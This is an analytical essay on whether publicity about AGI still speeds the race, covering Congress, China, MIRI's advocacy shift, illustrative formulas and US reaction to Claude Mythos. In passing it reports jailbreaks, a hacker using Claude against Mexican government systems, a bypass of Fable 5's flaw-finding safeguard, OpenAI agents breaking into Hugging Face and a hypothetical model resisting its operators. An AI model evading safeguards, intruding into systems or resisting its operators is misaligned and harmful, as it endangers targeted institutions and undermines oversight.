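Governments could take AGI seriously without acting drastically. In an online discussion headed *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one participant argued that the government does not know this, because officials who believed what AI companies say about their own plans would nationalise the companies or ban the work. That test is too strict, since Bessent's reasoning shows how somebody could take the stakes very seriously and conclude that the government must not get in the way. Another participant said that "the government" is too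 large and incoherent to know anything complicated, though some individuals, teams and perhaps agencies understand AGI well. This seems the better description, so a warning may still be new to some offices when others have already heard it.

Export policy is a fairer test of how much attention states pay to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. An administration that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first to build it would dominate, would have a strong reason to keep those chips at home. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That argument makes sense in a long commercial rivalry, but it is much less persuasive if the race will end soon.

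By mid-2026, 39 of the 535 members of Congress (21 Democrats and 18 Republicans) had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of human control over AI, up from only a handful by early 2023. Some campaigners say that the number doubles about every five and a half months, but that rate can't have held for the whole period, because even two members in early 2023 would have become more than 300 by mid-2026. Either most of the growth is recent or the campaigners' estimate is wrong.

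In a separate search, Claude looked up the public statements of every member of Congress, and another AI model scored how seriously each member took AGI. This produced a list of 21 members who seemed to take it seriously. Claude found no substantial statement about AI of any kind from 151 others. The list of 21 may be too long. The quotation given for Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, is that AI will probably be one of the most consequential technologies of the century, which people often say without having AGI in mind.

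Seven of the 21 worried mainly about losing to China and had said little or nothing about safety. They had grasped the power of AGI but not the danger, much like the friend in Karnofsky's story about how warnings go wrong. Public statements are an imperfect guide to members' views, since some may keep quiet to avoid sounding odd and others may have picked up the phrase from a staff member's notes.

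The tone of hearings suggests that AGI was still new to many members of Congress, since people who had been considering it for years would probably not have reacted as they did. In 2025 Jill Tokuda, a Democratic representative from Hawaii, asked a witness whether a country that lost control of its AI could unleash an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* records that at the same hearing the Republican Dusty Johnson guessed that what members had heard had "scared the hell out of many" of them. On another occasion the Republican Eli Crane asked a panel whether, in pursuing the race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

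By September 2026 some politicians wanted to ban the most powerful AI systems. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covers bills in the United States and Britain. Axios called Senator Bernie Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In Britain, more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament, roughly one in twenty, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers could oppose a ban and still worry about superintelligence, so the refusal doesn't show how worried they are.

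Outside Washington and London, AGI gets even less attention. The United Nations received 1,534 submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI governance. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed human extinction or disempowerment. Most submissions came from organisations interested enough in AI governance to write in. The EU's code of practice for the largest models, however, does list loss of control among the risks that companies should assess.

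Many diplomats have heard of AGI and dismissed it. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, noticed around an AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles find it slightly embarrassing to talk about very powerful AI, because they regard AGI as an American imperialist idea. If he is right, more publicity from American companies may do little to persuade them. Other messengers might have more success, so these governments could still come to pay more attention to AGI.

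Security analysts have taken up AGI faster than ministers have. For *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND and the University of Pennsylvania commissioned papers on how an AGI race would affect relations between nuclear powers. The editors let each contributor define "AGI" and "race", and the definitions differ. Donors to RAND's work on the geopolitics of AGI include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, though donors have no say over RAND's findings. So some of analysts' current attention to AGI is funded by people who were already worried about it in the early 2010s.

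### Is China racing to build AGI?

Bessent's argument holds only if China is trying to get ahead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, disputed stronger versions of that claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, and then to lasting dominance, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

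*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces a longer version of the same argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, but almost everyone who describes AI as a race for global dominance is in the West. Many of them benefit from describing it that way because it brings investment and looser regulation. There is a real race to AGI, but it is mostly between American companies.

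The point about motives is fair but doesn't settle much, since people can profit from a story that happens to be true. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of companies that have opposed rules on copyrighted material by saying the rules would hurt America's chances against China. That is a reason to distrust the companies on copyright, but we have to look at China to find out what it wants.

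China's main policy on the subject, the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, focuses on wide use. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI used in science, industry, consumer goods, health care and government. It set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, which China could meet with existing AI. This focus on adoption suggests that Chinese leaders don't think the first country to build AGI would win everything.

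Some Chinese companies do want to go further. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised Western investors in early 2025, has always described AGI as its goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to artificial superintelligence, and NBC News soon reported that China had started to talk about superintelligence and that Americans were taking notice. The Bank of China's trillion yuan and the travel warnings are consistent with a state that expects AGI, but equally consistent with one that wants a strong industry and doesn't want its engineers poached or detained.

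The disagreement has continued through 2026 without much new evidence about Beijing's intentions. Ferguson, writing in June, treated the contest between the two superpowers as real and barely controlled. Bessent took the contest for granted in September. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still relied on Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion from the previous year. Part of the trouble is that "race" can mean several things. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, distinguish five AI races between the United States and China, and a country could be competing hard in four of them while ignoring AGI.

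Most plausibly, the Chinese state is pursuing wide use of AI, and several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI with its support. Chinese officials have certainly heard of AGI, at least from American officials who repeatedly accuse them of wanting it. But they don't seem to have organised national policy around it, and they could still change their minds.

Mistakes about this can be dangerous. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the RAND volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's progress, whether or not those beliefs are true. Washington might therefore race because it believes Beijing is racing, even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right. The story of a race could become true even if, as he claims, it began as a fiction.

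### Who has noticed what

States and firms that are aware of AI, or even of AGI, aren't necessarily aware of particular dangerous capabilities. Governments have noticed cyberattacks more than most other dangers, partly because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, September 2026) found that recent cyber incidents and fears about developers losing control of their models were leading members of both parties to draft proposals.

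Campaigners who brief ministers describe officials in charge of AI who did not know what a jailbreak is (a way to get a model to ignore its safety rules). Meanwhile, Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that at least one hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government systems. So some lower-tier actors know more about what these models can do than some of the people responsible for regulating them.

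| Actor | Aware of AI? | Aware of AGI? | Aware of particular dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Yes: building it is their business | Yes: OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify | Yes for many: OpenAI paused some work after its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Large cloud companies | Yes: over $210 billion of capital spending in one quarter | Mixed: Google owns DeepMind, but Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in its results | Not known |
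| Stock-market investors | Yes: share prices move on AI spending and cloud growth | Not known | Not known |
| US administration | Yes: senior officials sit on Trump's task force | Partly: Bessent thinks the race decisive, but chip exports continue | Cyberattacks yes; others not known |
| US Congress | Mostly: one search found nothing substantial from 151 members | A minority: 39 members had discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026 | Cyberattacks increasingly, according to LaCasse |
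| Chinese government | Yes: AI Plus and heavy state lending | Has heard of it; whether it pursues it is disputed | Not known |
| Chinese AI companies | Yes | Some: DeepSeek and Alibaba name AGI or superintelligence as a goal | Not known |
| British government and Parliament | Yes: a state institute tests advanced models | Partly: more than 70 legislators want a superintelligence ban | Yes within the institute; elsewhere not known |
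| European Union | Yes: a comprehensive AI law and an investment plan | Partly: its code of practice covers loss of control | Uneven |
| Gulf states | Yes: a state-owned AI company and a giant data-centre campus | Not known | Not known |
| Lower-tier actors | Some | Not known | Uneven: at least one hacker has used Claude against a government |

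## Why would a crowded race make the worry outdated?

A newspaper article about the dangers of AGI will not persuade OpenAI to start building it, because OpenAI has been trying since 2015. People who call attention hazards outdated think that nearly everyone able to build AGI is now in much the same position, so warnings can do little further damage. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. Drawing attention to a dangerous idea adds risk only when it moves someone who was not already acting on the idea.
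2. Nearly everyone who could build AGI is already acting on the idea of building it.
3. So more publicity about AGI adds very little risk.
4. Publicity still does good, because it also reaches people who could prevent the harm.
5. So people who know about the dangers should discuss them openly.

This is the saturation argument. Anyone who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 should accept the rest, as long as the good done by publicity outweighs the small remaining risk.

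It is safer to say that the capable actors are "acting on" AGI than to say, as people usually do, that they have "noticed" it. The diplomats who find talk of AGI embarrassing have noticed the idea and dismissed it, so a better argument or a startling demonstration could still change their minds.

### Who makes the argument

In March 2025 the US government invited public comments on its AI policy, and people worried about AI discussed online whether their comments should mention AGI at all. One participant thought that persuading governments to believe in AGI was less risky than leaving them on their current course, because they already believed in AI and were doing most of what someone who wanted to speed up AGI would ask of them.

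Suppose a government subsidises data centres, relaxes regulation and courts chipmakers because it wants economic growth. If its ministers later come to believe in AGI, there may be few policies left for them to adopt that would speed up AI. On this view, premise 2 can be true even of a government that has never seriously considered AGI.

Seth Herd, who took part in the exchange, was less sure that so little was left to change. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (Herd, 2025) argues that governments treat AI as a security matter because they expect it to produce useful military technology, but that they don't yet seem to understand the stakes of AGI. Once they do, it argues, they will want to control AGI and keep others from getting it. Herd could not decide whether that would be good. Government control would mean fewer AGI projects and so fewer chances for a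 reckless one, but governments that have long distrusted each other would then be racing each other directly.

A researcher who had helped set up an AI testing group made an economic version of the argument in 2023. Many people were already trying to scale AI up as fast as possible and were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so each additional enthusiast would add less than the one before. The researcher also thought that the people driving progress were the least likely to learn anything from published tests, because they worked with the models every day. The researcher guessed, and called the guess wild, that the benefits of sharing such information were five to ten times as large as the harm from the acceleration it caused.

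Others in the field seem to have shared the conclusion, though not necessarily the reasoning. When Open Philanthropy planned grants for measuring what language models can do, a staff member worried about acting on a private misjudgement that more cautious colleagues would have caught, and so surveyed 47 relatively senior people who worked on AI risk. Thirty replied, and 25 of them were positive about the grants. This is reasonable evidence that the plan didn't just reflect one person's unusual view, but weaker evidence that it was safe, since people in a small field read the same essays and can make the same mistake.

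Widespread awareness can also be a reason to stay quiet. In another online discussion, a commenter argued that AI researchers, investors, governments and the United Nations were already well aware of the safety problem and had set up institutions to work on it. The commenter thought that involving the public would only simplify the debate and add momentum that nobody could control. If that were right, publicity would do almost no harm or good among the capable actors, and premise 4 would be false.

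Anyone who argues that people should speak out has to claim that the capable actors already understand how powerful AGI would be but not yet how dangerous. There are signs of this in Congress, at least, where some of the members who take AGI seriously worry mainly about losing to China.

### Counting the newcomers

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much depends on each premise:

extra actors = n × (1 − k) × c

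Here n is the number of actors who could act on an idea, k is the share of them already doing so, and c is the chance that a particular publication prompts any one of the rest to act. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose that 50 firms, governments and very rich people could have paid for a serious attempt at AGI in 2012. DeepMind was one of very few groups trying, so let k, the share already acting, be 0.05. If a widely read warning had a one in ten chance of prompting each of the others to try, it would have produced an average of 50 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 4.75 new entrants. If k had risen to 0.95 by 2026, the same warning would produce 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25, a 19-fold fall.

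The formula gives a very different answer for a single harmful capability. Suppose 1,000 lower-tier actors could use a new AI tool for fraud or sabotage, and a tenth of them already do. Most of the others will never see the article or won't bother to act on it, so let c be only 0.01. Publishing the article still produces 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 9 new users.

But people seldom publish only one warning. If each further article has the same chance c of moving whoever is left, the total moved after m articles is n × (1 − k) × (1 − (1 − c)^m). This cannot exceed n × (1 − k), because by then there is nobody left to move.

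| Illustrative case | Not yet acting | Extra actors after one publication | After ten publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2012 (n = 50, k = 0.05, c = 0.1) | 47.5 | 4.75 | about 31 |
| AGI in 2026 (n = 50, k = 0.95, c = 0.1) | 2.5 | 0.25 | about 1.6 |
| One capability, lower-tier actors (n = 1,000, k = 0.1, c = 0.01) | 900 | 9 | about 86 |

Even if journalists wrote only about AGI in 2026, they would add at most two or three entrants to the race. But ten articles about the single capability have reached less than a tenth of its possible newcomers.

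The 19-fold fall depends heavily on the guess about k, though. If the 50 actors are 20 firms and 30 governments, and all the firms but only ten of the governments are pursuing AGI in particular, then k is 0.6 and a warning produces two new entrants, so the risk has fallen by a factor of about 2.4 since 2012. The evidence that governments outside Washington and Beijing want AGI is thin, so 0.6 seems at least as defensible as 0.95. Someone who agrees with the participant in the March 2025 exchange would answer that the other 20 governments should count as already acting because they are building data centres and relaxing rules. Much of the disagreement over saturation is about how to count such governments.

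There is also little reason to hold c at 0.1 for 14 years. Anyone rich enough to build AGI who still hasn't tried has already seen ChatGPT and several years of headlines, so one more article is unlikely to change their mind. If c has fallen to 0.02, the 2026 figure drops to 0.05 with k at 0.95, or to 0.4 with k at 0.6.

The number of people a publication attracts also doesn't measure the harm they do. Nine more fraudsters might steal some money, while one more reckless AGI developer might do far worse. With 9 extra criminals against 0.25 extra AGI developers, the warning about AGI is still the more dangerous publication if an extra developer does more than 36 times as much harm as an extra criminal. People who think AGI could kill everyone would put that ratio vastly higher. For them, a 19-fold fall means that publicity is much safer than it was, but not necessarily safe.

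The formula leaves out actors who are already building AGI and might go faster, or more carefully, because of something they read. If publicity can still affect them in this way, premise 1 is too strong.

### When publicity only brings discovery forward

The formula treats each newcomer as someone who would otherwise never have acted, which is often wrong. An investor who first heard of AGI from a book in 2014 would probably have heard of it from ChatGPT in 2022. The book gave that investor an earlier start, and it is the extra time that we should count:

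extra actor-years = n × (1 − k) × c × T

T is the average number of years by which the publication brings forward an actor's start. Suppose that in 2012 the typical newcomer would otherwise have waited four years. The 4.75 entrants then amount to 19 extra actor-years. If in 2026 the typical holdout is only six months from being convinced by something else, 0.25 entrants amount to 0.125 actor-years. By this measure, the danger has fallen about 150-fold, because fewer actors are left to persuade and each would soon have started anyway.

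For someone who would never have found the idea alone, T lasts for as long as the idea stays useful. This matters most for criminals. If the nine new users of a harmful capability would have found it after two years, the publication adds 18 actor-years, almost as many as the warning about AGI did in 2012. If defenders close the gap within six months of the publication, it adds at most 4.5. (The publication may also be what prompts them to close it, a benefit that this count ignores.)

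Time gained by slowing AI early may also be partly lost later, as the overhang argument implies. In a 2023 discussion of AI agents built on language models, the researcher who wrote about scarce computing power guessed that speeding up progress by a day would slow it by half a day later, though any figure from zero to nine-tenths seemed reasonable. The researcher also thought a day would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because safety work and policy would be moving faster by then. The day lost now and the half day regained later would then be worth about the same, which is roughly why the researcher felt ambivalent about speeding AI up.

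If this argument is right, it is a reason to worry less about publicity in 2012 as well as in 2026. But it depends on rough guesses about how investment behaves over many years. It also gives no reason to worry less about criminals, because a fraudster who learns a trick two years early doesn't defraud fewer people later to make up for it.

### MIRI stops keeping quiet

For much of its history MIRI was wary of talking widely about AGI. In 2023 it changed course and made public advocacy a priority.

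A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* understood that the institute had deliberately withheld most of its work for fear of information hazards. An organisation can keep its research results private and still talk freely about the dangers of AI, but MIRI's staff were reportedly wary of that too. Gretta Duleba, whose appointment as communications manager MIRI announced in October 2023, said in an online discussion of the news that staff had long thought they should not say too much about how powerful AI could become, because other people would get excited and go faster. Her account was second-hand, as she had joined too recently to have seen this herself.

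By then the change was well under way. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast *Bankless*, and in March he wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs. The article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the new strategy the following January (MIRI, 2024). MIRI would now pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, explain its views to a broad audience, and continue some research, probably as a lower priority than the other two. Its earlier outreach had mostly been to technical people who might do the research themselves.

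Bourgon gave two main reasons for MIRI's turn to policy work. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which Bourgon would not have predicted at the start of the year. He still thought the policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but MIRI chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse. Yudkowsky has since also described the change as a response to technical work that would not finish in time.

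Both reasons are separate from the saturation argument, since an organisation could lose faith in its research and find the public sympathetic while still fearing that its warnings would attract new competitors.

Duleba did give the saturation argument, however. In the October discussion she wrote that many people at MIRI now thought AI development had captured so much energy and attention that it was "too late for keeping silent to be helpful". Her comment reported her colleagues' opinions, so it is good evidence that some of them reasoned this way and weaker evidence that this reasoning decided the institute's policy. She also said that people in the field had kept quiet for more ordinary reasons. They had expected outsiders to dismiss or misunderstand them, had thought it pointless to try, or had not wanted to frighten anyone. So even without the fear of a race, MIRI and its friends would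 probably have spoken less than they do now.

The change surprised some of the institute's followers. One told Duleba that a world in which a tenth of the population knew about superintelligence had always seemed a nightmare, because that awareness would speed up AI development. The follower had declined to help with a popular book on AI safety for that reason. They agreed to defer to MIRI but remained confused and apprehensive.

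In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It also asked people who had kept quiet about the danger, or had discussed it only with insiders, to reconsider. Its intended audiences included policy advisers with national security experience. One would expect these advisers in particular to hear that AGI is powerful and conclude that their own country must have it first. MIRI hoped to prevent this by telling policymakers bluntly that misaligned systems would kill everyone, including their own children, so winning the race would gain them nothing.

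MIRI was trying to lower the formula's c, the chance that a warning turns a listener into a competitor. A message about extinction probably has a lower c than one about military advantage, but OpenAI's founders had heard the extinction message and started a lab anyway.

Another part of MIRI's reasoning does not depend on how crowded the race is. A member of MIRI's communications staff has written that the institute avoids strategies whose success depends on "reactions to reactions to reactions" going as planned. Keeping quiet about AGI was such a strategy, because it made sense only if talk would excite listeners, their excitement would lead to investment, and rivals would respond to that investment. An organisation that distrusts long chains of predictions would have had a reason to speak openly in 2012 as well.

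One MIRI researcher, Lisa Thiergart, dissented from the new strategy. She wanted the institute to keep a substantial focus on research and to aim its arguments at scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies, where she expected more influence than with the general public. She did not mention the risk of starting a race in her published objection. Bourgon has since told a committee of Canada's parliament that AI companies were trying to build something that would make all cognitive labour economically redundant, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. On Duleba's account, people at MIRI used to avoid describing AGI's power so plainly.

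### Saturated with what?

The saturation argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is about the idea of building AGI. Even if everyone already knows about AI, a warning about it could still do harm by pointing people to something more specific. Every burglar knows that houses have windows, but the neighbour's notice still helps him by narrowing down which window to try.

Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several people independently discovered the research method that Janus kept quiet about, which is to have a model write out its steps. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. But it took much longer to become common knowledge, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because the technique didn't yet work very well. In the meantime, plenty of organisations were building language models, and most of them overlooked one of the most useful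 techniques for using them, even though they were already focused on AI.

A crowded race could make it more dangerous to draw attention to a method. In 2012 a laboratory that read about a promising technique might have needed years to find the money and staff to use it, whereas a leading developer can now put a team on it within days. Suppose one of 20 developers already uses a method, and a respected laboratory's praise has an even chance of persuading each of the others to adopt it. The formula gives 20 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 9.5 new users, far more than the 0.25 new entrants that a warning about AGI produced in 2026. The chance of persuading each developer, c, is so high because the developers are already committed to AI.

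On the other hand, T is probably short when so many capable people are searching. If the developers would have found the method on their own within three months, publication adds only about 2.4 actor-years. But three months can matter to firms that release new models several times a year, and these actors are already close to building AGI.

The same problem affects some proposals meant to make AI safer. In an online discussion of rules that would require AI companies to publish measurements of their most advanced internal systems, one commenter expected the disclosures to greatly speed up rival companies by pointing them towards the right research and helping them raise very large investments. Those rivals would already be in the race, so counting only new entrants would miss this harm.

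The gap between noticing AI and noticing a specific use of it is even wider for harmful capabilities. A criminal gang that uses a chatbot every day to write its emails has noticed AI, but it may never have considered that the same model could help it find a flaw in a bank's software. A news report could suggest the idea. If all 1,000 lower-tier actors in the example used AI regularly, the share already acting on AI in general would be 1, and the formula would give no extra users of AI. The share using the dangerous capability would still be 0.1, so a warning about that capability would still produce nine more users of it.

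## Can publicity still change what leading states and firms do?

Publicity could still influence developers already building AGI and governments that back AI without having thought much about AGI. The saturation formula doesn't fit either group well, and people disagree about which way publicity would push them.

### The valley of doom

In a 2025 online essay on ways to slow AI, a writer on AI policy argued that governments are most dangerous when they understand about half of the subject, and called this problem the "AGI awakeness valley of doom". In this account, the world's safety starts at a middling level, falls as a government becomes more aware of AGI, and reaches its highest point only when that awareness is nearly complete.

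A government that barely thinks about AGI can still slow AI down for ordinary reasons. Voters worried about jobs, deepfakes, or chatbots' effects on children press for rules, and companies have to spend time dealing with them. Public unease held back nuclear power and, in Europe, genetically modified crops in this way.

Once officials learn that AGI might give its owner a lasting military advantage, they conclude that the danger is China building it first. This is Karnofsky's competition frame, adopted by a state. Governments that think national survival is at stake tend to override ordinary objections, so the pressure that used to slow AI stops working. The writer cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed although governments openly acknowledged how dangerous the weapons were.

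To get out of the valley, officials would have to understand that a superintelligent system could escape anyone's control, including their own. A treaty with China would then look like self-defence. The writer admits that this conclusion is weak when it rests on national security alone. An American official who suspects China of hiding data centres, or who thinks America's own are safe from sabotage, could accept every premise about the danger and still want to race.

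Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if a government stays half asleep, 45% in the valley, and 10% if it wakes up completely. A campaigner who starts to wake it can't choose where it will stop. If it wakes up completely with probability p, and otherwise stops in the valley, the chance of catastrophe is 10% × p + 45% × (1 − p), which is below 30% only if p is above about 43%. If the chance of catastrophe in the valley were 60%, p would have to be above 60%. But if the risk with a half-asleep government is already as high as in the valley, any chance of waking it fully is worth taking.

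The weak point is the horizontal axis, "awakeness", which combines believing that superintelligence is possible, giving it priority, appreciating the military advantage, and seeing it as a threat to survival. The writer concedes that this is a confused concept. A minister who expects AGI soon but has never heard of loss of control is no closer to understanding that risk. More evidence that AGI is powerful will only make that minister keener, whereas one demonstration of a model resisting its operators might change the minister's view. If so, which facts officials learn, and in what order, matters more than how much attention they give AI in total.

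### Should anyone try to wake Washington?

Ngo thinks publicity can no longer change what leading states and firms do, or at least not in the usual way. In *What just happened?* he lists four mistakes that he believes people worried about AI are now repeating, one of which is trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. He leaves the detailed argument for a later post, but his account of earlier efforts suggests the reason. He sees three waves of effort to win over powerful outsiders, aimed first at Silicon Valley, then academic machine-learning researchers, then the US government. The first wave helped to produce OpenAI.

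He also thinks AI policy is unusually likely to backfire because politics is so adversarial. Even a pause in AI progress, which he says could be extremely good, could easily be carried out very badly. The only aim in this area he feels confident enough to work towards is justified trust between the main actors, such as rival companies or the United States and China.

Ngo distrusts a kind of reasoning he calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that their own contribution hardly matters, and end up helping to bring it about. His example is Altman's 2015 email to Musk. The argument that Washington will find out about AGI anyway, so somebody friendly should explain it first, uses the same reasoning. Officials probably will find out, so the argument could still be correct, but Altman's version sounded just as reasonable in 2015.

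Several people disagreed. One respondent agreed that drawing attention to AGI will inevitably cause some listeners to race towards it, but doubted that this proves anybody made a mistake, since there may have been no other route with a better balance of safety to speed. Another questioned how far the caution should go, and thought that people who fear superintelligence should not dismiss it as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble. A third proposed a simple rule, which is to say true and important things, not hide your views, and not speed the technology up yourself. Under that rule, it is fine to tell a senator that AGI may be near and dangerous, but not to present it as a weapon to get the senator's attention.

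A longer reply to Ngo defended drawing the US government's attention to AI because some companies will listen only to the government. The writer had Elon Musk's xAI in mind. Researchers can shame a company into changing if it cares about its reputation for safety, but otherwise only a government can force it to.

The most developed case for an alert government comes from Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. (Most of its staff tentatively agreed with him.) Marsh describes four ways the development of AGI could go:

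- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down and can check that the other is complying.
- Plan B: Washington backs a national lead of a year or more, sabotages rivals if it has to, and spends the lead on safety research.
- Plan C: companies race, and the one in front is somewhat worried about safety.
- Plan D: companies race, and the one in front is not.

He thinks A is much safer than B, and B is safer than C or D. As of 2025, he thought C or D was the most likely and A the least. In his view, only a handful of people across the three branches of government understood what was happening, and almost nobody believed the companies when they announced that they were building superintelligence.

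Plan B is roughly the valley on the graph, where a government has understood AGI's power and is racing China for it. Marsh calls this "pretty terrible" and fears that it could end in war. But he thinks leaving the companies alone would be worse, because at least one would probably rush to build a system that nobody controls. He therefore puts the left-hand end of the graph, where companies are unsupervised, below the valley floor, so alerting the government helps even if it gets no further than the valley. The essay's writer thinks the left-hand end might be safe enough to be worth keeping. They disagree about how dangerous unsupervised companies are, and neither has much evidence for ranking futures that nobody has seen.

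Marsh is careful about how to draw the government's attention to AI. He would create a small joint committee of Congress for two years, with power to summon company leaders and see confidential information, and would bring experts into the White House and the Commerce Department. He is much less comfortable with measures that help the United States race, such as a law letting the government pool the country's computing power. A stronger position might lead China to negotiate, or it might persuade Washington that it needs no deal. He also concedes that adding talent to government could do net harm if it leads to bad rules or helps a president take control of the industry, though he considers this a minor drawback.

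Ngo and Marsh ultimately want roughly the same outcome, with the United States and China trusting each other enough to hold back on AI. Marsh thinks a government that doesn't understand AI can't build that trust, while Ngo worries about what a government excited about AI will do before then.

Recent history gives some support to the worry that publicity can still change what states do. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that circulated widely in Washington. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he argued that the effective computing power behind AI could grow between a thousandfold and a millionfold in four years. He said this would be a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It could take AI from the level of a bright schoolchild to that of an expert worker, which made AGI by 2027 plausible.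 He acknowledged that AI could be catastrophic but still wanted the United States to speed up to stay ahead of China. That November, the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project-style programme.

The five-month gap between the two doesn't prove influence, since Congress created the commission to monitor China and it would probably have made such a comparison anyway. But people worried about AI had little reason to be surprised. One of them remarked at the time that the movement had always told people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, so some were bound to accept that and ignore the warnings.

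Some of Aschenbrenner's readers objected that a race was not the only possible outcome. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argued that the Chinese Communist Party had little interest in AGI and more reason to fear a race than to want one. Another reader was puzzled that he seemed to ignore international coordination, which they considered the obvious alternative. Aschenbrenner did mention hopes for a safety treaty but dismissed them as fanciful. Washington did not set up the programme that the commission wanted, so the events of 2024 showed that American officials readily see AI as a race, but not how they would act on that belief.

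### Washington reacts to Claude Mythos

In 2026 officials had to react to a real system, though it was alarming for its skill at hacking rather than for general intelligence. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic explained that it would not release the model generally but would give access to a group of large technology firms and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software. It warned that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less careful. In the same document it also made an argument for racing, writing that the new capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

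The following week Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Hill that many people in the administration were realising that AI had not levelled off as some officials had predicted the previous summer, and that they would have to "get involved". He said the administration had not prepared for this.

Publicity may not deserve all the credit. Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department, the government's cybersecurity agency and other senior officials before the announcement, and the National Security Agency got access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The US government would therefore have known about Mythos without any press coverage. The coverage mattered more for politicians who had not been briefed and for foreign governments, which had no other way to learn of it.

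Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. Under this order, the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in a leaked draft. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

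The order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", also promotes AI by directing federal agencies to accelerate its use for cyber defence, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation (quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). The administration wanted no regulation, but the order was its first step towards inspecting models, and it described that step as help for industry.

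Ten days later the US government went much further. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public version with added cybersecurity safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 without a licence, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

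Accounts of the reason for the restrictions differ. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that officials feared the models would be used by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg, which read the same letter, reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing laws on technology useful for intelligence. Both accounts can be true, because a letter can name a legal category of danger without explaining why these models had become dangerous that week. Anthropic gave a more specific reason, saying officials had told it that someone had found a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 looking for software flaws. The company replied that the bypass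 had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

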